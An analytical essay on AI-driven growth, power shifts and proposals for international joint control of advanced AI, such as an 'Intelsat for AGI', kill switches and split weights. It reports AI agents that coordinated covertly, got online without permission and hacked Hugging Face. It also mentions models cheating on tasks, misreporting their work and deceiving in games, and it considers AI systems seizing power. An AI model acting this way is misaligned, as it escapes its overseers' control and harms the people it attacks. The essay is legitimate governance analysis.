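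In their notation, output is AK^β, where A is the stock of ideas and K is everything that investment can add to. If K includes only machines, β is below 1 and returns diminish. If K also includes AI workers, β can reach 1, so that doubling K doubles output. If 100 dollars of machines and AI workers then produce 40 dollars a year, and the economy reinvests half of that, the 100 dollars becomes 120 after a year and 144 after two, ignoring wear and tear. The economy therefore grows by 20 per cent a year. If some of the AI workers do research, A rises too, and growth speeds up.

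Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with a technological one, in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. No economy can grow infinitely, so the result is better read as a sign that growth could become very fast than as a forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the strength of the economic loop in practice as an open empirical question.

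There is more evidence on AI research itself. If AI systems did all of it, better software would let the same computers run more or better AI researchers, but each improvement would take more work than the last. Economists summarise the balance with r, the number of times the automated workforce doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1.2, the workforce grows 2.3-fold with each doubling of total research. The next doubling needs only twice as much work, so it takes 13 per cent less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, and progress slows.

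Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But they, a group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics, accept that there is little data. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce such an explosion.

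*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models self-sustaining AI progress without assuming full automation. AI must become able to do more kinds of research task and need less computing power for each one. Efficient AI researchers are little use if people still have to do the crucial steps, and a fixed stock of computers cannot run AI on every task unless each task takes less computing power. Progress sustains itself only if the returns to both kinds of improvement exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks, based on the length of task that AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of the simulations, ranging from none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains to 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The model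 leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so the true odds may be lower.

### Why growth might stay slow

Faster progress in AI would not speed up economic growth by the same amount. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly, called weak links. For example, even with infinitely fast design software, a builder would still have to wait for concrete to dry.

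In their simulations of the American economy, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI instead makes the whole economy improve as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The results are preliminary. The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes them in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He reports that growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but he expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

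History also supports Jones. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises one of his illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but raises output by only 19 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If tasks with a share s of the economy become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). When s is one half, output rises by 19 per cent if σ is 0.2, but by 100 per cent if σ is 0.5.

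Other economists expect even less in the near term. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by a total of at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53 per cent, because AI struggles with tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success (*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026)). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year.

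The two camps disagree more about how many tasks AI will take over than about theory. Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth once no weak links remain, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume from the start that AI can replace labour flexibly. Past steady growth is good evidence about partial automation but little evidence about full automation, since no earlier technology could do every job.

### Does AI make its holder stronger?

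AI could raise incomes slowly and still change the balance of power quickly, which would make it more like the mountain pass between the two kingdoms than like their vineyard. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, because an attacker needs to damage only one essential part of an economy. A superhuman programmer would add little to national income by itself, but someone could use it to break into the financial system.

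The clearest evidence comes from computer attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without orders to do so. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and meant each to work alone, but Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the company. The attack is evidence that AI can do serious damage, but also that its owner cannot always direct it, which makes it less useful to a state as a weapon.

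Armies have used AI too. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Ukrainian drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones. Russia also uses AI to guide drones, so Ukraine's advantage is smaller than those figures suggest.

All this evidence concerns particular operations. Nobody has measured how much better AI would raise a state's chance of winning a war.

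### Could a lead become decisive?

A lead of a few months matters more when progress speeds up. At ten times today's speed, a rival three months behind would be missing about two and a half years of progress at the present pace. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use this effect to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes the argument furthest. It suggests that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, might become, in effect, a world government. The project might automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building AGI. The note describes this scenario as speculative, and it depends on progress being fast, long-lasting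 and concentrated in one place. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could take it over.

A lead in AI might not give a state lasting dominance, since the American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. The leading state would also have to find and disable its rivals' nuclear submarines and mobile missiles before it could dictate terms to them. That would take sensors, ships and aircraft, which are slower to build than software. Forethought adds that other countries might threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment, to get access to the leader's AI.

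Leads in AI have also been short so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Commercial leads change quickly too. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026 but regained momentum with new models and lower prices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Neither comparison covers models that companies use only internally, so the real gap may be wider.

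Even a state with much better AI may be slow to benefit from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Both reasons seem especially likely to apply to armies and government departments.

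AI companies fit this pattern less well. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that AI can spread very quickly inside an organisation whose work is all digital. An explosion in AI research would need fast adoption only inside such organisations. Turning the results into military power would still depend on slower institutions, unless the AI could do damage through computer networks alone.

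A decisive lead could endanger the peace even if it is unlikely. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, a declining state attacked if it expected its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than about 23 percentage points in a year. A government might wrongly expect AI to give its rival such a gain. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

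### Control of the long-term future

Every past ruler has died, and successors have changed or lost the institutions they left. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could end this pattern. A digital system can store its goals exactly, make many copies and correct any copy that drifts. AI officials and soldiers would not age or change their minds. If such a system also had no outside rival, whoever set its goals could fix the world's institutions for millions of years or longer, an outcome often called lock-in.

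Lock-in depends on several conjectures all being true. Someone would have to gain a decisive lead and keep it. The AI would also have to follow its instructions faithfully, and today's systems sometimes disobey, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Copying an old goal exactly does not determine how to apply it in a situation its author never imagined. The argument shows that lasting control is conceivable, but the evidence is far too weak to give it a reliable probability.

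The resources at stake would be vast. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, and our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in 2013 that probes travelling at half the speed of light could eventually reach more than 100 million galaxies. The amount of energy is well established, but it is uncertain whether anyone could ever collect it.

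The value of the long-term future to a co-ruler depends on how much it cares about distant events. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the Sun's entire output a thousand years from now would be worth about a billionth of today's energy use, roughly the share of French public spending that Andorra's tribute represented. If explosive growth put that output within reach in a century, it would be worth about 100 billion times today's energy use. Diminishing returns would reduce that figure enormously, but a ruler whose returns didn't diminish would consider almost any chance of controlling the future worth a great risk.

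### AI beside the historical cases

The table compares the prizes on one scale. For AI, it gives the extra yearly income a country would have after ten years, as a share of its income without AI. The low figure comes from Acemoglu, the middle one from the bank Goldman Sachs, and the high one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out these estimates and a scenario in which growth rises steadily to 18 per cent a year by 2045.

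| Prize | Yearly worth as a share of income | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Andorra's tribute to the French co-prince, 1990 | under a billionth | recorded |
| Andorra's whole economy, beside France's | about 0.1% | measured |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, beside American income | about 0.4% | measured, partly from press reports |
| AI, low estimate | 1.25% | model |
| Coal and steel in the early 1950s | about 5% | rough calculation |
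| AI, middle estimate | 7% | model |
| Occupied Germany in 1946, beside the Soviet economy | perhaps 40% | rough estimate |
| AI, growth rising to 18% by 2045 | about 43% | conjecture |
| AI, growth of 30% a year from the start | about 1,000% | conjecture |

On the low estimate, AI is a smaller prize than coal and steel, which six countries regulated together for fifty years. On the middle estimate, it is slightly larger than coal and steel. If growth rises steadily, AI is a prize on the scale of occupied Germany, where the four powers' joint council stopped working in less than three years. Growth of 30 per cent a year would make AI worth many times the rivals' existing economies, and no rivals have ever shared something that large.

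These figures probably overstate what co-rulers would divide. Much of the gain from AI would go to the people and firms that use it, whoever controlled the models, just as the profits from coal and steel stayed with the companies.

Even if the low estimate of AI's value is right, its effect on the balance of power could raise the stakes above those in the cases where joint rule lasted, as happened with atomic energy in 1946. If rivals caught up with the leader in AI within a few years, that effect might resemble the bomb's. A lead that nobody could ever reverse would have no historical precedent, whether or not AI made the world much richer.

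## Could joint control of transformative AI last?

No government has offered to share control of advanced AI with a rival, but researchers have drafted ways for states to do it. The most detailed plan copies Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Such plans can be tested against the bargaining models, which suggest that a plan can help joint rule last by making a seizure of control more harmful to the side that attempts it, less likely to succeed or easier to reverse, or by reducing what that side would gain.

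### What Intelsat was

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It wanted partners mainly for political reasons, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). A shared system would be a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, spread American influence in developing countries and stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to organise the system. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements. Each member invested in the system, paid to use the satellites and received a return.

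Members' votes depended on their international telephone traffic. The United States had about 60 per cent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, but it needed members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes to pass important decisions. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members decided most things unanimously.

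In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. The United States, the strongest member, thus gave up its majority by treaty, roughly on schedule. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

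Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but the stakes were low. COMSAT raised 200 million dollars when it went public, about 0.03 per cent of American national income at the time. Armed forces built their own satellites, so most of the effect of satellites on national power lay outside the consortium. A dissatisfied member could launch its own satellite, as several eventually did, instead of seizing the shared ones. The Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, never shared control and set up its own smaller network in 1971.

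### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which includes a draft treaty. He expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them for others to criticise. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, with the last four included for their role in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later and buy shares.

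| | Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Intelsat from 1973 | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | about 60%, never below 50.5% | at most 40% | 52% |
| Who runs the work | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, by 1979 | AI companies under contract |
| Rival systems | not allowed | allowed after a set procedure | no very large training runs without permission |
| Terms | temporary | lasted until privatisation in 2001 | temporary, until 2045 at the latest |

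The other eight founders would share 15 per cent of the equity. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that keep the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

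The requirement for the founders' consent matters more than it seems to, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, just over two thirds. Unless the treaty fixed the US vote at 52 per cent, only the need for the other founders' consent could then stop the United States, and the draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

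The United States is also the member most able to seize the project. If its share of the income is s, the stake limit becomes c(1−δ)/(q−s). With the earlier figures (a seizure that costs 10, and a δ of 0.95), a 52 per cent share changes the limit as follows:

| American chance of a successful seizure | Stake limit with equal shares | Stake limit with 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
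| 55% | 10 | 17 |
| 52% | 25 | none |

The larger share hardly helps unless the chance of success is already close to one half, so the plan depends on physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut them all down. The project would also encrypt the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could reassemble them.

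Suppose the project's value depended entirely on its computers, and the United States would permanently lose the foreign half if it seized the project. Even a seizure certain to succeed would then leave it with half of the prize, slightly less than the 52 per cent it already had. But the United States could rebuild. If that took three years, the loss would be worth only about 7 per cent of the prize, and a seizure with a 70 per cent chance of success would be worth 65 per cent of the prize. Rebuilding would have to take about 14 years to deter a seizure with those odds. The allies could lengthen the delay by refusing to sell equipment, since one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Their control over the chip industry may protect them better than the switches do.

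The kill switches have to work against a government with soldiers inside the building. That government could disconnect the data centres before its partners reacted, or remove the switches once it had control. According to Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, says no current technical measure can guarantee that a kill switch would work. Splitting the weights is a safeguard only "if technically feasible", and it protects a stored model better than one in daily use, because running a model normally requires all its weights.

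Switches also give a lot of power to members with little to lose. The smaller founders would each hold less than 2 per cent of the equity on average. One of them could threaten to shut down the project to get better terms, or a rival could bribe or hack a small founder into shutting it down.

A more basic limitation is that the founders are allies. China would receive a little under 1 per cent of the equity under the formula for countries that keep the rules, in return for giving up its own large training runs. If it also bought all the equity on sale, it would have about 24 per cent, which is too little to block a major decision. The project would promise not to use its AI against the sovereignty of countries that cooperated, but it would have to keep that promise after becoming much stronger than them. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal model weights, cut corners on safety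 or attack data centres if they expected the project to become a world government. It proposes offering them large benefits and credible reassurances, but only the benefits are easy to deliver.

Like Intelsat, the plan includes a promise to renegotiate, with final terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier. In Fearon's model of bargaining, states hold out longer for terms that will last longer, so temporary terms should be easier to agree on. Forethought adds that people will design better institutions once advanced AI can advise them. But the renegotiation would come when the strongest member's power was greatest and still growing. Until then, votes would stay fixed so that no country could gain control by multiplying its population, including its digital citizens. The distribution of votes could therefore become very different from the distribution of power, which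 would give rising members a reason to demand more.

### Open Global Investment

A government might be slower to confiscate a company than to break a treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments anywhere can buy. A single country might own up to 20 per cent. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

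Bostrom expects that breaking those promises will become more tempting as the company's profits grow. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories and jobs across many political districts, but an AGI company would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for mass unemployment. He therefore wants many influential people to own shares, just as mining companies sometimes bring in powerful local families when they invest in risky countries.

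In the bargaining model, this makes the cost of a seizure rise with the company's value, because shareholders would have more to lose. That is better than a fixed cost, which the company's value could grow to exceed. But a government could compensate its own citizens and confiscate only the foreign shares, leaving its own elite little reason to object. Bostrom would also put data centres in several countries and give foreign governments a joint means of shutting down those in the United States. These measures would lower the chance of a successful seizure, but they depend on the same uncertain technology as the switches in the Intelsat plan.

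In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader objected that no foreign government would now believe an American guarantee. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American assets in large amounts, so they may trust American property law more than other American promises. Another reader answered that he owned such assets but had no faith in how the United States would govern AI. Both points are reasonable. Investors can sell bonds if they lose confidence, but a rival that had given up its own AI programme could not quickly get it back.

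The proposal does little about the power effect. Foreign shareholders would receive profits and some votes, but the host government could still keep the best models for its own army and ban their export. Bostrom accepts that China would probably continue its own projects even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect it. He expects the shares to make rivals slightly less desperate, and he intends the proposal only for the period before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The proposal's main advantage is that it requires little change, since some AI companies, now including Anthropic, are already on the stock market.

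### What governments have agreed

Actual diplomacy is much more modest than either plan. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except in what they call the talks. The White House uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China uses "AI Dialogue".

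Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep a person involved in all military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI launch major operations by itself. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions a way for each side to check what the other's armed forces do.

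The United States and China kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips. At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports, while Xi has called for shared, open-source AI and wider cooperation. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

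In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. The companies promised to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check that monitoring, and have independent board members review the results. On 3 December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

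None of this gives two powers authority over the same thing. The talks with China are a shallow agreement, much like the air safety centre in Berlin, but they could still prevent an accidental war. Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), and he expects the two sides to share methods of testing models. If AI agents attacked a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face in July, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the attack was not the start of a seizure.

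The effect of the chip restrictions is less certain. They may keep China so far behind that it has no realistic chance of seizing a lead. But if Beijing came to believe that the US lead would soon be decisive, it would be in the position of Powell's declining state, which is better off acting while it still can.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals might find it easier to share a prize before they know who is likely to get it, as the parties to the Antarctic Treaty did. Suppose that two states each start with a holding of 1 and have an even chance of winning a prize of 100, and that each values its total holding by the natural logarithm. Sharing equally is worth 3.93 to each and a contest for the whole prize is worth 2.31, so both prefer to share. If one state pulls ahead and has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a contest is worth 4.15 to it, more than sharing, so it would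 rather break the agreement.

The usual objection to early deals is that they are easy to sign because nobody knows what they will have to give up, and they fail when the winner finds out. Joint occupation of Oregon failed this way once settlers had made the land valuable. Companies that build mines abroad face the same problem. They get good terms while the mine is a risky idea, but the host government demands more once they have spent the money and found the ore.

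One reply is that the United States kept its promise to renegotiate Intelsat even though doing so ended its majority, but the low stakes limit how much that proves. A better reply is that an early deal can change what the leader can do later. In the example, the leader goes on sharing as long as its chance of a successful seizure stays below 85 per cent. If both rivals have diminishing returns, then, an early agreement does not have to keep them equal, as long as it leads to enough data centres abroad, and enough mutual dependence in the supply of chips, to make a seizure fail at least one time in six or seven. If the leader had constant returns, the agreement would have to hold its chance of a successful seizure to about one half.

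Safeguards also weaken over time. A lock designed in 2027 may have to hold against a government with the AI of 2035, which could be much better at breaking locks. Dependence on foreign factories should last longer, because even with very good software, a government would need years to replace a foreign chip industry.

Timing also makes agreement harder. Forethought expects the United States to be more willing to join an international project if its leaders believe an intelligence explosion is possible, because other countries would then make stronger threats and the gains would look larger. But by then the leaders will probably also know who is ahead. While AI seems no more important than electricity, the main reason to agree is to share costs, and American companies have raised plenty of money without foreign governments.

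### Dividing control into many parts

A seizure is less likely to succeed if the attacker has to capture several sites at once. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance at each of three sites has a 51 per cent chance of capturing them all. With four sites the chance is 41 per cent, which is too low for an equal co-ruler to attack, however large the prize. This assumes that the attempts are independent. If one piece of malicious software could take over every site, having several would add little protection.

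Bostrom describes a system of keys that would divide control without giving any one country a veto. Each country regularly sends a coded message to the data centres, which keep running only if they receive a minimum number of messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four, at least six would have to stay silent to stop the machines. This is better than a switch that partners have to reach in an emergency, because a government that occupied the data centres would still lack the other countries' keys.

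With more keys, there are also more ways for shared control to fail without anyone seizing it. The occupying powers in Germany needed unanimity and soon could not agree on anything important. Lower thresholds avoid that deadlock, but they let a group of countries outvote the one with the most at stake, which gives that country a stronger reason to leave.

AI models also differ from islands and dams because a thief can copy them. Copying leaves the owner's model intact, so by itself it is closer to partition than to seizure, and it may even reduce the chance that one side becomes dominant. But it defeats any attempt at joint control of dangerous technology. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader suspected that stopping the technology from spreading out of a multinational project would be "hard, if not impossible", and that this alone might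 make the project undesirable. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make secrets harder to protect. Its proposal to split the weights addresses only part of this problem, since people who work on a model learn how to make another.

### Sharing income without control

Brazil and Paraguay share a dam's output, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait share oil revenue, without giving each other any new means of attack. AI companies could share profits in the same way. Bostrom argues that a tiny share might be enough if AI produced an astronomical fortune, because a person with ten solar systems could satisfy nearly every personal need as well as a person with a thousand galaxies.

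A rough calculation supports him, within limits. Suppose a country that is behind has a 20 per cent chance of winning the race, and the prize is worth 100 times what the country would keep if it lost. If it values its holdings logarithmically, it would give up the race for about 1.5 per cent of the prize, which is not far above the share that China would receive free under the Intelsat plan. If it saw only an even chance that the winner would go on paying, it would want about 5 per cent. If payment were certain but its returns did not diminish, it would want 20 per cent.

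Bostrom accepts that sharing the gains from AI would not satisfy people who mainly want to be ahead of others. A more serious problem is that AI brings strategic power as well as income. A country that gave up its own AI programme in return for dividends would become weaker every year relative to the country paying them, and would have no way to collect if the payments stopped.

American politicians are discussing how to share AI income at home, which could make it harder to share with other countries. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the major AI companies through a $7 trillion fund, which would pay every person in the country $1,000 a year. His plan would also give the public votes. It would leave less for foreigners to own and might give American voters a direct interest in keeping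 foreign competitors out.

### Slowing down

Slower progress makes the prize grow more slowly, which raises the stake limit if a seizure would be final. In the earlier example, cutting growth from 4 to 1 per cent a year raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.0. Slower progress also spreads any shift in power over more years, which gives the rising side time to compensate its rival.

The proposal with the most influential backer is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the world could relax as safety research improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and has begun to publish its own figures. OpenAI worries that people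 will lose control of AI, whichever country owns it, but a cap on capability would also limit how much power whoever leads in AI could gain.

A rival can also break an agreement to slow down. A company with a three-month lead loses it by pausing for three months while its competitors carry on, and OpenAI says that its own pause in September hurt its competitive position. Governments also have to worry about secret training runs, which they could not detect from perplexity figures but might detect from the electricity and chips the runs need. Trump's promise at the Shenzhen summit to stop anything that would "control or stifle" the technology makes an official American slowdown unlikely for now.

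Rivals might maintain joint control through threats instead of trust. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a member of the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, suggested that every nuclear-armed country has something like a veto over superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes a world in which states deter each other from trying to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Without any treaty, this would make seizing control more damaging to the state that tried it and less likely to succeed. But each side would have to judge correctly when the other was close to a decisive lead, and a mistake could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

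### If the co-rulers are AI systems

Governments may hand more of their decisions to AI, and AI systems may come to hold power themselves, with or without anyone's consent. Two such systems sharing a prize would face the same choice as rival states, to keep sharing it or try to seize it all. But their values and their ability to make promises could differ from those of states.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems would have diminishing returns, valuing each additional unit of something less than the last. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out how much they valued different quantities of the same thing. A logarithmic curve often fitted the answers very well, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation*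 that the preferences measured this way can change with the format of the question. A model's answers about hypothetical gains are also weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

Competition could favour systems with constant returns even if they were rare at first. If 100 systems each took ten gambles in a row, with a 70 per cent chance of doubling their resources each time and a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, about three would survive. Together, those three would own about 29 times as much as 100 cautious systems that never gambled. The example assumes that opportunities like this keep arising and that the cautious systems don't unite against the gamblers. If they do unite, they could quickly eliminate the gamblers.

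This difference in values would matter much less if the two systems could make credible promises. Suppose a prize is worth 1,000, a seizure costs 10, and whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Two systems with constant returns would each expect 690 from striking first, so no division could satisfy both. If they could both bind themselves at the same moment never to strike first, the alternative to sharing would be an even fight worth 490 to each, so both would accept 500.

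Researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, have studied how software might do this. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe from betrayal, because an opponent's program that was changed to cheat would no longer be a copy. No state can show a rival its future intentions so directly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for games of this kind. Some of the programs cooperated, and others tried to deceive.

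AI systems might also be better than people at upholding a deal. They could check a rival's data centre for violations without revealing its other secrets. They would not be replaced after an election, and a copy could carry out a promise exactly as the original made it. This would help with Chadefaux's problem of new leaders who do not feel bound by their predecessors' promises.

Present systems are a long way from this. Their behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody can read as a set of rules, and a government that showed its partner one model could secretly run another. They also differ in how they respond to the future. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of a repeated game in which players could cooperate or cheat. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when exploited.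 Patience could also make joint control harder to sustain. A system that expected to exist for centuries might have a δ of 0.999, which would lower the stake limit from 2.5 to 0.05 where a seizure would be decisive.

Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments can also support threats and extortion, and that a system may bind itself by mistake to something it cannot undo. If two systems each committed in advance to taking 70 per cent of the prize, conflict would be certain because neither could back down. The optimistic case therefore requires AI systems that can bind themselves together, to the same terms and at the same time, since the ability to bind themselves separately is enough for the pessimistic case.

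Two AI systems that trusted each other completely might also have no reason to share control with people. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people could give AI systems a reason to cooperate by letting them own property and make enforceable contracts. Each side would then gain from trade and have something to lose from conflict. But a system that became much stronger might no longer need the trade or fear the courts. Nobody could then enforce its promises to the people who shared power with it, just as nobody could enforce the Soviet Union's promises to Finland in 1939.
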